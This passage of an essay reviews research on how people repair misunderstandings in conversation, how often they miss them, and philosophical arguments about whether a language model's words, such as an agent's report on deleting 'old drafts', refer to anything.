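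The easiest way to reach understanding also depends on the medium. Face to face, a listener can time an "okay" so that it doesn't interrupt, or break in at the word that causes trouble. Letters and emails don't allow this, but the writer can revise a message before sending it, and the reader can reread it. Clark and Brennan therefore expect writers to work harder to prevent misunderstandings rather than rely on the reader to repair them. *Conversational repairs on Reddit* (2025) found that users of that online forum commonly start repairs but often do not complete them, perhaps because nobody there is obliged to reply. If the manager emails the instruction about the drafts and leaves for the day, the colleague's question may come too late to help.

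### Finding names for shapes

The principle of least collaborative effort comes from an earlier experiment. In *Referring as a collaborative process*, Clark and Wilkes-Gibbs (1986) seated pairs of students with an opaque screen between them and gave each student an identical set of 12 cards. Each card showed a tangram, a black figure made of seven simple shapes that may suggest a person or an animal but isn't clearly either. One student, the director, had to get the other, the matcher, to arrange the matcher's cards in the same order as the director's. They could talk as much as they liked. Each pair did this six times, with a new order each time, and after every round the researchers told them which cards were in the wrong place. Researchers like tangrams because partners usually start with no common ground about what to call them, according to *Direct and indirect linguistic measures of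 common ground in dialogue studies* (2023).

Eight pairs took part. The directors used an average of 41 words per figure in the first round and 8 in the last, and their average number of turns per figure fell from 3.7 to about one. One director first said that a figure "looks like a person who's ice skating" but with two arms stuck out in front. In the second round, the director called it "the person ice skating that has two arms?", with a rising tone to invite the matcher to object. From the fourth round on, the director just said "the ice skater".

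Much of the saving came from repairs that the pairs no longer needed:

| Share of figures that involved | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 | Round 5 | Round 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| only a description and an acceptance | 18% | 55% | 75% | 80% | 88% | 84% |
| a matcher's request for more description | 36% | 12% | 8% | 3% | 1% | 3% |
| a matcher's own addition for the director to confirm | 37% | 12% | 8% | 6% | 1% | 2% |
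| a further exchange after the matcher had accepted | 35% | 12% | 6% | 6% | 1% | 5% |

Matchers sometimes prompted the director to add detail without explicitly asking, by saying "um" in a doubtful voice or staying silent when a reply was due. This supports Clark and Brennan's view that speakers want some positive sign that they have been understood before they go on.

The matchers also helped choose the names. One director described a figure as a person carrying something that stuck out to the left, with what looked like an upside-down hat. The matcher asked whether this was the guy pointing to the left, and the director agreed. In the next round, the director called the figure "the guy pointing to the left".

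Familiarity with the figures probably accounts for some of the shortening, but much of it seems to need a partner who can accept or reject what the speaker proposes. Clark and Wilkes-Gibbs cite earlier work by Robert Krauss and Sidney Weinheimer, in which speakers shortened repeated descriptions only if the listener could speak in return, and shortened them less when talking to a tape recorder. The number of cards left also matters within a round, since a shorter description is enough to single out a card when few remain. In the first round, the directors used about 4.6 fewer words with each successive position. But the number of cards left falls in the same way in every round, and by the sixth the drop was only 0.4 words per position.

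"The ice skater" is therefore a convention that two people made together. Other names would have worked as well, as with "wabo", the word that Steels's robots settle on for orange things. Other directors called the same figure a "ballerina" or a person with a leg sticking out behind. But the students already had a language and many likenesses to draw on, so they didn't have to invent a code from nothing. All but 17 of the 576 descriptions compared the figure to something familiar. The name works because the students have a modest form of shared intuition, since both know what skaters look like and can see one in a black shape.

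The pairs did not always end up seeing the same thing. One pair never agreed on what a certain figure looked like, and the director called it "your monk and my machine-gun". They could still put the card in the right place, because it was enough to know which figure the other person meant.

These agreements about names are also provisional. In *The Flexibility of Conceptual Pacts* (2016), speakers again shortened names to a bare noun by the third mention, but they lengthened them as soon as a similar picture appeared that the short name might also fit. Similarly, people in an office who have called a report "the draft" for months will need a longer phrase when a second report begins.

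The pairs of students in Clark and Wilkes-Gibbs's experiment misplaced only 2% of the cards. However, someone who knew the right answer told them about every mistake, which usually doesn't happen in conversation.

### Asking for repair in twelve languages

Clark and Wilkes-Gibbs point out that matchers tried to pinpoint what was unclear in a description with questions such as "putting a shoe on?" or "kind of standing up?", whereas "What?" would have told the director very little. These matchers were American students solving a puzzle, but Dingemanse, Roberts and colleagues (2015), in *Universal Principles in the Repair of Communication Problems*, looked for the same behaviour in ordinary conversation around the world.

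Researchers filmed families and friends talking informally, often while eating or preparing food, in 12 languages from eight language families. The languages included English, Italian and Mandarin, as well as Siwu in Ghana, Yélî Dnye in Island Melanesia and Argentine Sign Language. In 48.5 hours of conversation, the researchers found 2,053 cases in which a listener signalled trouble with what someone had just said, or about one every 1.4 minutes. After each case, the next nearly always followed within five minutes.

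Three types of request, alone or in combination, cover these cases in all 12 languages:

| Type | Example | What the listener has grasped | What the speaker usually does | Average length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open request | "Huh?" | That somebody said something | Repeats it | 3.7 characters |
| Restricted request | "Who?" | Everything except one part | Repeats or clarifies that part | 10.4 characters |
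| Restricted offer | "She had a boy?" | Enough to propose a reading | Confirms it | 13.0 characters |

If the manager had mumbled, the colleague might say "Huh?" and the manager would have to repeat the whole instruction. Asking "Which drafts?" would show that the colleague had understood that someone should clear out drafts by Friday, so the manager would only have to say which ones. If the colleague asked "The annual report ones?", the manager could confirm with a nod.

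Dingemanse and colleagues conclude that people make the most specific request for clarification they can, even though "Huh?" is short and leaves the work to the speaker. They estimate that 39% of requests were open, like "Huh?", when nothing in particular interfered with the talk. This rose to 78% when there was noise while the speaker was talking, and to 76% when voices overlapped or the listener was busy with something else. When all these problems occurred together, it was close to 100% in every language. People also became more specific when a first request had not solved the problem. After an open request failed, only about 17% of the next attempts were open.

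The researchers could not see how much each listener had understood, so they inferred the preference from the circumstances in which people chose each type of request. The inference seems sound for noise, because someone who has missed most of a sentence can't ask "Who?" about it. They also found that when the troublesome remark was an answer to a question, only 9% of requests were open. The researchers suggest that answers are easier to anticipate and therefore easier to process. A listener who has just asked where somebody is going already expects a place, and needs to catch very little of the reply to offer a guess.

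A more specific request takes more effort from the listener but leaves less for the speaker to do. On average, the request and its solution together were about as long as the remark they repaired, but about 1.7 times as long as randomly chosen remarks. This pattern held in all 12 languages, as we would expect if people try to keep their joint effort low.

Social rank also affects how people ask for repair. Sidnell and Vũ (2024), in *On the division of labor in the maintenance of intersubjectivity*, studied 96 requests for repair among friends and colleagues in cafés and restaurants in Hanoi. Vietnamese speakers mark who is senior in the words they use for "I" and "you", even within one generation. Seniors regularly said the equivalent of "huh?", while juniors rarely did and tended to repeat what the senior had said and ask for confirmation. So a "huh?" may mean that the listener caught almost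 nothing, or that the listener doesn't feel obliged to make a more specific request. The study included only 19 people, and the other kinds of request showed no clear difference by seniority.

### What a good guess requires

To ask "the annual report ones?", the colleague has to know that the team has been writing an annual report, that old versions of it still exist, and that a manager would want them gone. A newcomer who had heard every word might only be able to ask "Which drafts?". Someone with very odd expectations could make a worse guess, such as "the contract that's waiting for a signature?". Shared expectations reduce the number of likely readings and make the first guess nearly right, which keeps repair short enough for people to bother with it every minute or two.

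A wrong guess can still be useful, because it shows the other person what was misunderstood. In one of Sidnell and Vũ's recordings, three men who run a software company together were discussing its money. Hoàn asked whether a certain amount was what another party had invested, and Ba replied, "What? No, we borrowed that!" If Hoàn had said "Huh?" instead, Ba would probably have repeated himself, and Hoàn might have misread the same words again. Likewise, the manager can say "clear out the old drafts" three times without finding out that the colleague takes "old" to mean "dated before June". An open request works better for mishearing than for misinterpretation. An AI agent can type any of the three requests, but whether it does so when it should has to be tested separately.

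All of this depends on the listener suspecting a problem. If the listener doesn't, the speaker may still notice from the reply that something has gone wrong. Albert and de Ruiter call this third position repair, because it comes after the original remark and the response to it. In their example, the speaker says "No, I mean Al". The manager would be doing the same by correcting the colleague after hearing "I've started on the emails". The 2,053 cases include only trouble that a listener signalled, so they leave out repairs of this kind.

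Listeners who suspect a problem sometimes keep quiet. *Suspending the next turn as a form of repair initiation* (2015), a study of Argentine Sign Language, describes asking for repair as something people would prefer to avoid because it holds up the conversation. Clark and Wilkes-Gibbs say that a listener who asks may offend the speaker, by implying that the remark was unclear, or may look incompetent. They suggest that listeners therefore sometimes pretend to understand and hope to fill in the gaps later. They also cite a study of job interviews in which the interviewers often stopped to clear something up but the applicants never did. A junior colleague may say "OK" to an instruction about drafts for much the same reason.

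Researchers can't count the misunderstandings that neither person notices, because no one asks for clarification. One repair every 1.4 minutes could mean that people catch nearly all their misunderstandings, or that they have many and catch only some. Researchers can't tell which is true from recordings of natural conversation, because they usually have no independent record of what each speaker meant.

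## Does shared experience make misunderstandings easy to notice?

Recordings of natural talk don't show the misunderstandings that nobody notices, but experimenters can create misunderstandings themselves. If they decide in advance what a speaker is to mean, or insert a stray message into a chat, they know when communication has failed and can check whether the participants know it too. These experiments test the second step of the argument from shared experience, that a wrong reading looks odd. Testing the first step, that people with similar experience attach their words to much the same things, requires comparing what many people think about the same word.

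### How many concepts of a penguin are there?

Marti, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Latent Diversity in Human Concepts*, asked 1,799 people in the United States questions such as whether a finch is more similar to a whale or to a penguin. Half of them judged animals and half American politicians. Each person was given one target from a list of ten and compared it with all 36 possible pairs of the other nine. Every question came up twice, and people also guessed how many out of 100 others would give the same answer.

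People repeated their own answer 88% of the time, so they were not choosing at random. They agreed much less with one another. The paper gives an average of 50%, with a range from 33% to 62%, and explains that two people picked at random are as likely to disagree as to agree. This is puzzling. If a share *p* of people choose "whale" and the rest choose "penguin", the probability that two of them agree is

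p² + (1 − p)²,

which is never below ½. An average of exactly ½ would require an even split on every question, yet on some questions more than 80% of people gave the same answer. The 50% presumably measures something other than plain agreement, and the rest of the analysis does not depend on it.

Marti and colleagues then used a statistical model to group people whose 36 answers were similar. The model is biased toward a small number of groups and adds another only when people's answers differ by more than their own inconsistency would explain. With up to about 100 people judging each word, it found 5 to 13 groups for the animals and 9 to 19 for the politicians.

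To estimate how many more groups exist outside the sample, they borrowed a method from ecology. An ecologist who has caught many species only once can infer that there are probably others still to catch. In its basic form, the estimate is

total = groups found + ((n − 1)/n) × f₁²/(2f₂),

where n is the number of people, f₁ is the number of groups with one member and f₂ the number with two. Suppose that 100 people fall into ten groups, of which four have one member and two have two. The estimate is then 10 + 0.99 × 16/4, or about 14. Using a refined version of this formula, Marti and colleagues conclude that common nouns have at least ten to thirty variants. In a second experiment, 1,000 people answered yes-or-no questions such as "Is a finch smart?", and the model found between 6 and 11 groups for the animals.

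Two randomly chosen people had about a 14% to 70% chance of belonging to the same group for the animals, depending on the animal, and a 13% to 33% chance for the politicians. Over most of the range of actual agreement, people guessed that about two-thirds of others would agree with them. Even people whose answer almost nobody else gave usually thought that they were in the majority. People's guesses did rise for the questions with the most agreement, though, so they had some idea of where others would agree.

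It is less clear that each group has its own concept. A penguin is like a chicken because both are birds, and like a seal because both swim. Two people who know the same facts about penguins could consistently answer differently if one thinks first of ancestry and the other of habitat. Marti and colleagues acknowledge this weakness in similarity judgments, but argue that stable differences must reflect some underlying difference. In the second experiment, participants were asked about features directly, which avoids this problem but raises another. People who disagree about whether seals are graceful may understand "graceful" differently, not "seal".

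The study also provides little evidence about what experience contributes. Celeste Kidd, its senior author, suggests in Scientific American's *People Differ Widely in Their Understanding of Even a Simple Concept* that someone who has watched penguins waddle may think they are heavy, while someone who has learned that birds have light skeletons may think they are light. Her explanation is plausible, but the method does not identify what causes the differences. The participants were also fairly homogeneous, so the results show that people with broadly similar lives can differ a good deal, but not whether people with less in common would differ more.

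### When the differences matter

People who disagree about whether penguins are heavy would still point to the same birds at the zoo. No one confuses penguins with albatrosses, according to Scientific American. Agreeing on what a word refers to is enough for much of what people do with words, as it was for the tangram partners with their monk and machine-gun. Likewise, a manager who thinks of old drafts as clutter and a colleague who thinks of them as a record of the team's work will usually pick out the same files.

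The differences matter when a task depends on a feature that people disagree about. If a keeper asks an assistant to move the heavy birds first, the two may have different birds in mind, even though they would agree on the name of every bird in the zoo. An instruction to delete "unimportant drafts" could be misunderstood in the same way.

People can also disagree about the edges of a category. Marti and colleagues cite a 1973 study by the linguist William Labov, in which people drew the line between cups and bowls at different heights and widths and disagreed most about unusual examples. They also cite an 1893 case in which the US Supreme Court had to decide whether a tomato was a vegetable for tax purposes. Everyone in court could recognise a tomato, but their disagreement about how to classify it came into the open because money depended on the answer.

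People can disagree over a word even when the case isn't borderline, as Liu, Marjieh and colleagues (2025) found with cartoon faces in *Two paths to variation in semantic judgments*. They had 253 people adjust the faces to look as happy, as sad or as ambiguous as possible, with each person continuing from where the last had stopped. Another 684 people then rated 1,028 of the faces for six emotions. As expected, the raters disagreed most about whether a face expressed something positive or negative when it came from the ambiguous set. But their ratings of how happy a face looked varied more for the clearly happy faces than for the ambiguous ones. Liu and colleagues adjusted for differences in how people use rating scales, but most faces had only about ten ratings, and cartoon faces are a narrow test.

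If this holds for other words, people should catch one of the two sorts of disagreement more easily than the other. Someone who sees a borderline case tends to feel unsure and has a reason to ask. For example, a colleague who finds a draft only partly out of date may well go back to the manager, while one who is confident that "old" means "dated before June" has no such reason to ask.

### Chats with the wrong person

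*Do We Notice when Communication Goes Awry?* (Galantucci and Roberts, 2014) tested whether people notice when a conversation stops making sense by secretly mixing up their chats. Two students in separate rooms exchanged messages for 15 minutes about a cartoon of five famous people, while another pair discussed a cartoon of five other people. Four times, for 30 seconds each, the software sent each student's messages to someone in the other pair. Every message still appeared under the label "Partner".

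Before running the experiment, Galantucci and Roberts described a similar situation to 20 students and professors, all of whom expected the partner to notice. After the real chats, the researchers told the participants that some conversations had been mixed with others and offered $3 for guessing correctly whether theirs had been.

In the first study, the pairs had to find colour differences between their two copies of the cartoon. Eleven of the 19 students whose answers were consistent said that their chat had been crossed. In the second, the pairs discussed which of the five people they would most and least like to spend a day with, and 10 of 15 said that their chat had been crossed. Depending on the study and on whom the researchers excluded, between 27% and 42% of people did not notice the crossing.

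Some of the others had probably guessed. When Galantucci and Roberts ran 20 more people with no crossings at all, 6 of them said that their chats had been crossed. We can make a rough correction for this. Including people with inconsistent answers, 26 of the 40 participants in the crossed chats said "crossed", or 65%. If *d* is the share who really noticed, and the rest guessed "crossed" as often as the people in normal chats, then

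0.65 = d + 0.30 × (1 − d),

which gives *d* = 0.5. On this estimate, only about half of the participants noticed anything. The samples are small, so the true figure could be a good deal higher or lower.

The conversations usually contained signs of the misunderstanding. Most participants had received at least one message about a person or object that was not in their cartoon. Four outside judges, who read the transcripts and knew what to look for, misclassified only one of the 20 crossed transcripts in the first study and four of the 20 in the second.

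Messages that cross at random from one conversation into another vary in how strange they are, so Roberts, Langstein and Galantucci (2016), in *(In)sensitivity to incoherence in human communication*, wrote the stray messages themselves. In one study, the message referred to a famous person as one of the six people in a picture, although that person was not shown. In the other, the message clashed with the partner's gender. For example, a student who had just met a male partner might read, under his name, "of these six Marilyns kind of an icon for women like me". Across both studies, 26 of the 68 people with reliable answers said their conversation had been normal.

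Roberts and colleagues then told everyone that a message had been inserted and asked them to find it in the transcript. Of the 26 who had noticed nothing unusual, 12 now picked the right line or one within three lines of it. A few may have been lucky, but many people seem able to find an oddity once they are looking for it.

One explanation is that listeners are too good at making sense of what they hear. People normally assume that a remark is relevant and look for an interpretation that makes it so. This is how a colleague works out what "clear out the old drafts" means. Galantucci and Roberts suggest that the same habit may lead people to explain away a remark that is out of place. A student who reads about somebody who isn't in the cartoon may think their partner is joking or has changed the subject. If so, shared intuition helps people find a sensible reading whether or not the speaker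 meant it, and a wrong reading looks odd only if they can't make it fit.

Another explanation is that little depended on these chats. The students were strangers passing the time, and they may have cared more about having a pleasant conversation than an accurate one. Galantucci and Roberts note that pilots and air traffic controllers follow strict protocols because they need accuracy. The experiments are therefore probably better evidence about casual talk than about instructions, although people also give many instructions in casual talk.

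### Thinking that one has been understood

In the crossed chats, the people reading the messages had to notice the problem. Speakers have a different opportunity to notice a misunderstanding, because they know what they meant. In *Speakers' overestimation of their effectiveness*, Keysar and Henly (2002) gave speakers ambiguous sentences such as "The man is chasing a woman on a bicycle" and told them which meaning to convey. Each speaker said the sentence to a listener, who chose between the meanings. The speaker then judged which meaning the listener had chosen.

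Speakers thought listeners had understood them 72% of the time, but listeners had understood only 61% of the time. When a listener had misunderstood, the speaker still thought they had been understood in 46% of cases. The University of Chicago Chronicle reports that this happened even though the researchers had warned speakers about the ambiguity, and that listeners were as confident when they were wrong as when they were right.

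Knowing the intended meaning does not seem to fully explain why speakers make this mistake. It can mislead them, since a speaker who means that the man is on the bicycle "hears" a telling pause after "woman" while the listener hears nothing special. But Keysar and Henly also tested people who overheard the sentence and knew the intended meaning, and these people did not consistently overestimate the speaker's success. The student newspaper Chicago Maroon gives their average estimate as 56%. Keysar compares the speakers to people who prefer lottery tickets whose numbers they picked themselves. Trying to make something happen may make people think they have more control over it than they do.

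The experiment allowed no back-and-forth, and the speakers did not choose their own words. In ordinary talk, someone might simply say that the man was on the bicycle. The researchers accept that people may avoid some of these ambiguities, but doubt that they avoid most.

In *The Extreme Illusion of Understanding*, Lau, Geipel and colleagues (2022) also studied listeners, including some who didn't know the speakers' language. They recruited 120 pairs of native Mandarin speakers and seated each pair back to back. The speaker read out 12 phrases, each with four possible meanings, and tried to convey one that the researchers had chosen at random. For example, "What have you been up to?" could express suspicion that the other person had been unfaithful or was planning a surprise, anger that they were half an hour late, or ordinary curiosity. Later, 120 Americans who knew no Chinese heard the recordings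 and chose from the same options in English.

Listeners guessing at random would be right 25% of the time. The Mandarin-speaking listeners were right 44% of the time but thought they were right 85% of the time, and the speakers expected them to be right 70% of the time. The American listeners were right 35% of the time but thought they were right 65% of the time, and the speakers expected them to be right 50% of the time.

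Two people can repair a misunderstanding only if at least one of them suspects it. In 61% of cases, the Mandarin speaker and listener both thought they had succeeded, and in about half of those cases they were wrong. They also could not have relied on feeling unsure, because confidence was only weakly related to accuracy, with an average correlation of 0.17 for these listeners and 0.23 for the speakers.

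If the argument from shared experience is right, people should judge their understanding better when they have more in common with the speaker. Ren, Grant and Keysar (2026) tested something close to this in *Can Italians Understand Spanish?* by varying how similar the speaker's language was to the listener's. Italian and Mandarin speakers each heard recordings in either Spanish or the Northern Jiangsu dialect of Chinese, neither of which they spoke. Native Spanish speakers also heard the Spanish recordings.

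| Experiment | Listener's language | Language heard | Actually right | Thought they were right | Overestimate (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lau and colleagues | Mandarin | Mandarin | 44% | 85% | 41 |
| Lau and colleagues | English | Mandarin | 35% | 65% | 30 |
| Ren and colleagues | Spanish | Spanish | 42% | 89% | 48 |
| Ren and colleagues | Italian | Spanish | 40% | 80% | 40 |
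| Ren and colleagues | Italian | Northern Jiangsu | 26% | 54% | 28 |
| Ren and colleagues | Mandarin | Northern Jiangsu | 30% | 83% | 53 |
| Ren and colleagues | Mandarin | Spanish | 32% | 77% | 45 |

Each group of listeners overestimated their understanding more when the language was closer to their own. The Mandarin speakers were no better at interpreting the Chinese dialect than Spanish, but they were more confident about it. On the same recordings, the Spanish speakers were only about two points more accurate than the Italians, but their estimates of their own accuracy were about nine points higher. Ren and colleagues also cite an earlier finding that speakers overestimate their listener's understanding more when the listener is a spouse than when the listener is a stranger.

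These experiments test less than their titles suggest. All the listeners had the sentence in their own language and a list of possible meanings, so they mainly had to interpret a tone of voice. More importantly, the researchers assigned the meanings at random, which removed the circumstances that shared experience helps people interpret. In real life, someone who arrives half an hour late and hears "What have you been up to?" can probably guess that the speaker is angry, and a couple will know whether a birthday is coming up. The experiments show that familiarity can increase confidence much more than accuracy when it doesn't help with the task, but they don't show that friends and colleagues understand each other badly.

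Shared experience may well prevent many misunderstandings by improving people's first guesses about what others mean, while making the remaining ones harder to notice, because people who feel that they understand each other have little reason to check.

### What people born blind know about colour

If shared experience is important, people who lack a whole kind of experience should have trouble with words that depend on it. Philosopher John Locke thought that someone born blind might learn facts about colour, such as that marigolds are yellow, without understanding colour. Kim, Bedny and colleagues (2021) tested this idea in *Shared understanding of color among sighted and blind adults*.

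Blind participants were less likely than sighted ones to say that bananas are yellow or that stop signs are red, but both groups reasoned about colour in much the same way. Both thought that two bananas, or two stop signs, were more likely to have the same colour than two cars. They also made similar predictions about invented objects and gave similar explanations of why things have the colours they do. Roughly, a banana's colour depends on the kind of thing it is, a stop sign's on its function, and a car's on the buyer's preference.

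The blind participants presumably learned this through conversation, but they do not seem simply to have memorised what sighted people told them. In a 2019 study of what people know about animals' appearance, Kim, Elli and Bedny found that blind and sighted people largely agreed about size, shape and texture but disagreed most about colour, even though colour was the easiest of the features compared for sighted people to describe. The blind participants appeared to work out an animal's appearance from what kind of animal it was and where it lived. This would explain why they shared the general principles more fully than the particular facts. Someone who knows that members of a natural kind tend to look alike can infer that two bananas are the same colour, but must be told that the colour is yellow, which sighted people may seldom mention.

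So people do not need the same sensory experience to draw many of the same inferences from a word. People born blind do not know what yellow looks like, and may lack the ability to recognise it that Harnad would require for directly grounding the word. This does not show that experience is unnecessary, because they have peeled bananas, crossed roads and talked all their lives with people who can see, and can connect what they hear about yellow to that experience. Whether a language model could learn as much from text alone is a separate question.

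A blind person and a sighted friend could talk sensibly for an hour about why companies paint their vans bright colours without finding out that they disagree about the colour of one company's vans. They would find out quickly if the friend had to use the blind person's description to find one of those vans in a car park.

### Misunderstandings with a visible result

Lau and colleagues tell the story of a man named Y. Bassok who phoned a travel agent to book a ticket. The agent asked for his first initial and last name. He said "Y", and she replied, "Because we need it for the reservation." He realized at once that she had heard "why", so he explained that Y was his initial and spelled out his surname: B, A, S, S, O, K. She said "OK" and sent him a ticket in the name of Y. Bass. She had heard the last two letters as the word "OK". Her reply fitted both interpretations, so he noticed this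 mistake only when he saw the ticket.

People tend to notice a misunderstanding when it leads to a reply or an action that would not make sense if the listener had understood. A misplaced card or a wrong name on a ticket is easy to catch because someone who knows the right position or name will look at it. Two people usually don't notice that they associate different things with penguins, because nothing they do depends on the difference.

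The practical results of a misunderstanding don't always reveal it in time. Lau and colleagues describe a 2010 study of young doctors handing over their patients at the end of a shift. For 60% of the patients, the doctor taking over did not identify as important what the departing doctor considered most important. Both thought the handover had gone well. They shared a profession, a hospital and a language, and were talking about something that mattered to them both. Some of these cases may have been honest differences of medical judgment, but where they weren't, the first sign of a misunderstanding might have been a patient getting worse.

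In the drafts example, Maria will notice that her version is gone as soon as she tries to open it. If the colleague has deleted a page that nobody needs until next year's report, the mistake may stay hidden until then. If the manager wanted the drafts archived but the colleague deleted them permanently, the shared folder will look as tidy on Friday as if the colleague had understood.

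## Do a language model's words refer to anything?

People born blind can connect what they hear about colour to a lifetime of touching, moving and acting. A language model trained only on text has no such experience. If an AI agent reports, "I removed the old drafts," its manager takes "drafts" to refer to the drafts themselves. But the word may refer to them only because the manager reads it that way, as with the tags in the filing program.

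### The octopus on the cable

In 2020, Emily Bender and Alexander Koller argued that no system could learn meaning from text alone. Coelho Mollo and Millière retell their best-known example. Two English speakers are stranded on neighbouring islands and send each other telegraph messages through an underwater cable. A superintelligent octopus taps the cable. It knows no English, but it works out which signals tend to follow which. Then it cuts the cable and answers both castaways using only these patterns.

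Bender and Koller expected the octopus to be found out eventually. They argued that if a castaway asked how to build a coconut catapult, the octopus would not know what to suggest, because it has never perceived the objects involved. Coelho Mollo and Millière point out that language models often answer such questions plausibly. The octopus is at some disadvantage in this comparison, because it learns from only two people's messages, while a model's training text covers far more. Still, critics can no longer cite this kind of failure as evidence that models lack meaning.

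The rest of the argument does not depend on the octopus failing. Bender and Koller define meaning as a relation between words and what a speaker intends to communicate, and the octopus does not intend to communicate anything about coconuts. Even if the castaways never notice the switch, the octopus's signals seem to have meaning only because the castaways interpret them. Many people share this intuition, but the example stipulates that the octopus has only statistical patterns. Those patterns came from people who handle coconuts, and the two sides disagree about whether that is enough to connect the octopus's signals to coconuts.

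### What assertions cannot teach

Bender and Koller made a similar argument about computer code. A system that sees only code, they said, has no information about what the code does when it runs. One reply is that real code contains tests. A programmer who writes "x = 3" and then "assert x == 3" expects the test to pass, so even a reader who knows no programming has evidence that "x" and "3" have the same value there. Merrill, Goldberg and colleagues (2021), in *Provable Limitations of Acquiring Meaning from Ungrounded Form*, asked whether a system could learn the meanings of a language's expressions from enough assertions of this kind. They made these assumptions:

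1. Every valid expression has a value, which may change with the surrounding text but not with anything outside the text.
2. The learner can ask whether any two expressions have the same value in any context, and the answer is always correct.
3. The learner has unlimited memory and can ask as many questions as it likes, but it must stop at some point.
4. To succeed, it must store a representation of each expression. From these alone, without more questions, it must always be possible to tell whether two expressions have the same value in a given context.

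The learner can succeed if each expression always has the same value, a property that Merrill and colleagues call strong transparency. In simple arithmetic, for example, "2+6" always equals 8. The learner goes through all possible strings in a fixed order, shortest first, and stops at the first one with the same value as the expression. That string is "8" for both "2+6" and "3+5", so the learner stores the same representation for both.

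Now suppose that a language consists of programs that check whether some number *n* is less than M. M is the same in every program, but the learner doesn't know what it is, and it may be infinite. The learner wants to know when "n < M" has the same value as "True". It tries *n* = 10, 500 and 1,000, and each time the answer is that they are the same. If M is infinite, they will always be the same. But if M is 1,001, the learner will have received the same answers, although "1,001 < M" is false. It will have stored the same representations in both cases, so it must be wrong in one of them. The same problem arises however many numbers the learner tries, because M could be infinite or just above the largest of them.

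Merrill and colleagues compare M to a cryptographic key, because anyone who knows it can work out what every program does. Under the theorem, a human programmer limited to the same questions would fail too. The theorem depends heavily on there being infinitely many possibilities. Merrill and colleagues note that if *n* has a maximum, the learner can find what it needs by repeatedly halving the range, which would take about 20 questions for numbers up to a million. The definition of success also allows no mistakes, although people who understand a language often make them.

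Merrill and colleagues say they have proved nothing about natural languages, though they expect a similar result to hold. English seems harder in one way, because what "the old drafts" refers to depends on the office and the month as well as on the surrounding words. But ordinary text may contain other kinds of evidence, such as people correcting each other or describing what they did after an instruction. The paper allows for such evidence but does not analyse it.

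*Transparency Helps Reveal When Language Models Learn Meaning* (2022) describes experiments on actual networks. Models trained only on expressions from a strongly transparent logical language could consistently tell which ones had the same value. When the researchers removed only the transparency, the models had difficulty. This fits the theorem, but larger models or more data might still overcome the difficulty.

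### Meaning from relations among concepts

A learner that succeeds by Merrill and colleagues' standard can identify which expressions share a value, but it may not be able to identify what "8" stands for. Some theories of meaning, such as conceptual role semantics, would count this as a good start, because they hold that a concept gets its meaning from its relations to other concepts. For example, someone understands "draft" partly because they infer that a draft may change and that a final version should follow. Steven Piantadosi and Felix Hill argued in 2022 that language models capture important aspects of meaning in this way, as Floridi, Jia and Tohmé (2025) report in *A Categorical Analysis of Large Language Models*.

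The meaning of words like "and" and "or" may consist entirely of relations, and Coelho Mollo and Millière accept that a model could learn these words fully from text. Relations also provide evidence about what other words refer to. In *Syntax, semantics, and symbol grounding, simplified*, Armstrong (2020) supposes that an unknown word "gavagai" means either a rabbit or a cooked meal, and that "snark" means fur. If speakers nearly always expect snark where there is gavagai, then "gavagai" probably means a rabbit. However, we must already know what rabbits and cooked meals are to choose between the two meanings.

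Armstrong also imagines an encyclopaedia written in Linear A, a Minoan script that nobody can read. It contains a lot of information about the world, but it is almost useless without a short text in both Linear A and English. Similarly, a model's network of relations might need only a few connections to the world to become informative about nearly everything.

Relations alone do not seem to determine reference. Mandelkern and Linzen (2023), in *Do Language Models' Words Refer?*, explain this with a thought experiment by the philosopher Hilary Putnam. Twin Earth is just like Earth except that the clear liquid in its rivers is a different substance, XYZ, instead of H₂O. Before anyone knows chemistry, people on both planets draw the same inferences from the word "water". They drink the liquid, wash in it and expect it to fall as rain. Yet the word refers to H₂O on Earth and to XYZ on Twin Earth.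 Piantadosi and Hill can accept this, since they called their paper *Meaning without reference in large language models*. But then their argument does not establish that the agent's word "drafts" refers to drafts.

### Words with a history

Externalists such as Putnam and Saul Kripke hold that "water" refers to H₂O largely because of the word's history, rather than the inferences people make with it. People on Earth have always used the word for the liquid around them, which is H₂O.

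Mandelkern and Linzen apply this to language models. Suppose that ants at a picnic happen to leave a trail that looks like the sentence "Peano proved that arithmetic is incomplete", and that Luke, who is taking a logic class, texts the same sentence to a friend. Kurt Gödel proved this, so Luke has said something false about the mathematician Giuseppe Peano, while the ants have said nothing. Even if Luke has never met Peano and has read nothing about him except this false sentence, his word "Peano" still refers to Peano, because he got it from a community whose use of the name goes back to the man.

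A model trained on the same sentence gets the name from the same community. Mandelkern and Linzen conclude that receiving only strings of symbols doesn't rule out that a model's words refer, because the history of those strings can fix what the words refer to even if the model has no access to that history. They do not claim to have proved that a model's words do refer. That depends on whether the model belongs to the speech community, as Luke does and the ants do not.

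One reason to doubt that a language model's words refer to anything is that reference may require a certain intention. *Making AI Intelligible* (2024) discusses Kripke's view that somebody who learns a name must intend to use it for the same thing as the person they heard it from. Someone who decides to call their cat "Peano" lacks this intention, so they are no longer using the name to talk about the mathematician. Mandelkern and Linzen think the intention can be implicit, because children refer to things without thinking about reference, but leave open whether a model can have even an implicit intention.

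A thought experiment about a man named Izzy is meant to show how little contact with the world reference requires. Izzy has lived since birth in a sensory deprivation chamber, and his only contact with the world is a screen that displays text and responds to his brainwaves. He learns to write messages such as "Get me out of here!", and most people would probably say that he can refer to the mathematician Peano. The example is less helpful than it looks, because Izzy is human and seems to want something, so people may credit him with reference because they assume he has the intentions that a model might lack.

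Even if the externalists are right, this gives a principal little reason for confidence. Putnam observed that many people can't tell an elm from a beech, but their word "elm" still refers to elms because they use it for whatever experts call an elm. A gardener who can't tell the trees apart may cut down the beech when asked to cut down the elm. Likewise, an agent's word "draft" could refer to drafts and the agent could still delete the wrong files. Mandelkern and Linzen also distinguish what a word refers to from what a speaker uses it to refer to, and the history of the word "draft" doesn't determine which files the manager meant on a particular day.

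### Training that connects vectors to the world

*A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) raises the further objection that inheriting a causal link from human language may not be enough for reference. A model's internal states may also need to have acquired the function of representing things in the world. Coelho Mollo and Millière try to show how training could give them this function, so that both the vectors inside a model and the words it produces refer to things.

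They require that a state carry information about something and that it was selected because it does. Smoke carries information about fire but does not represent it, because nothing selected smoke for that purpose. Certain neurons in the visual system do represent edges, since evolution favoured animals whose neurons responded to them. If such a neuron fires when there is no edge, it misrepresents what is there, and on this theory anything that can represent must also be able to misrepresent.

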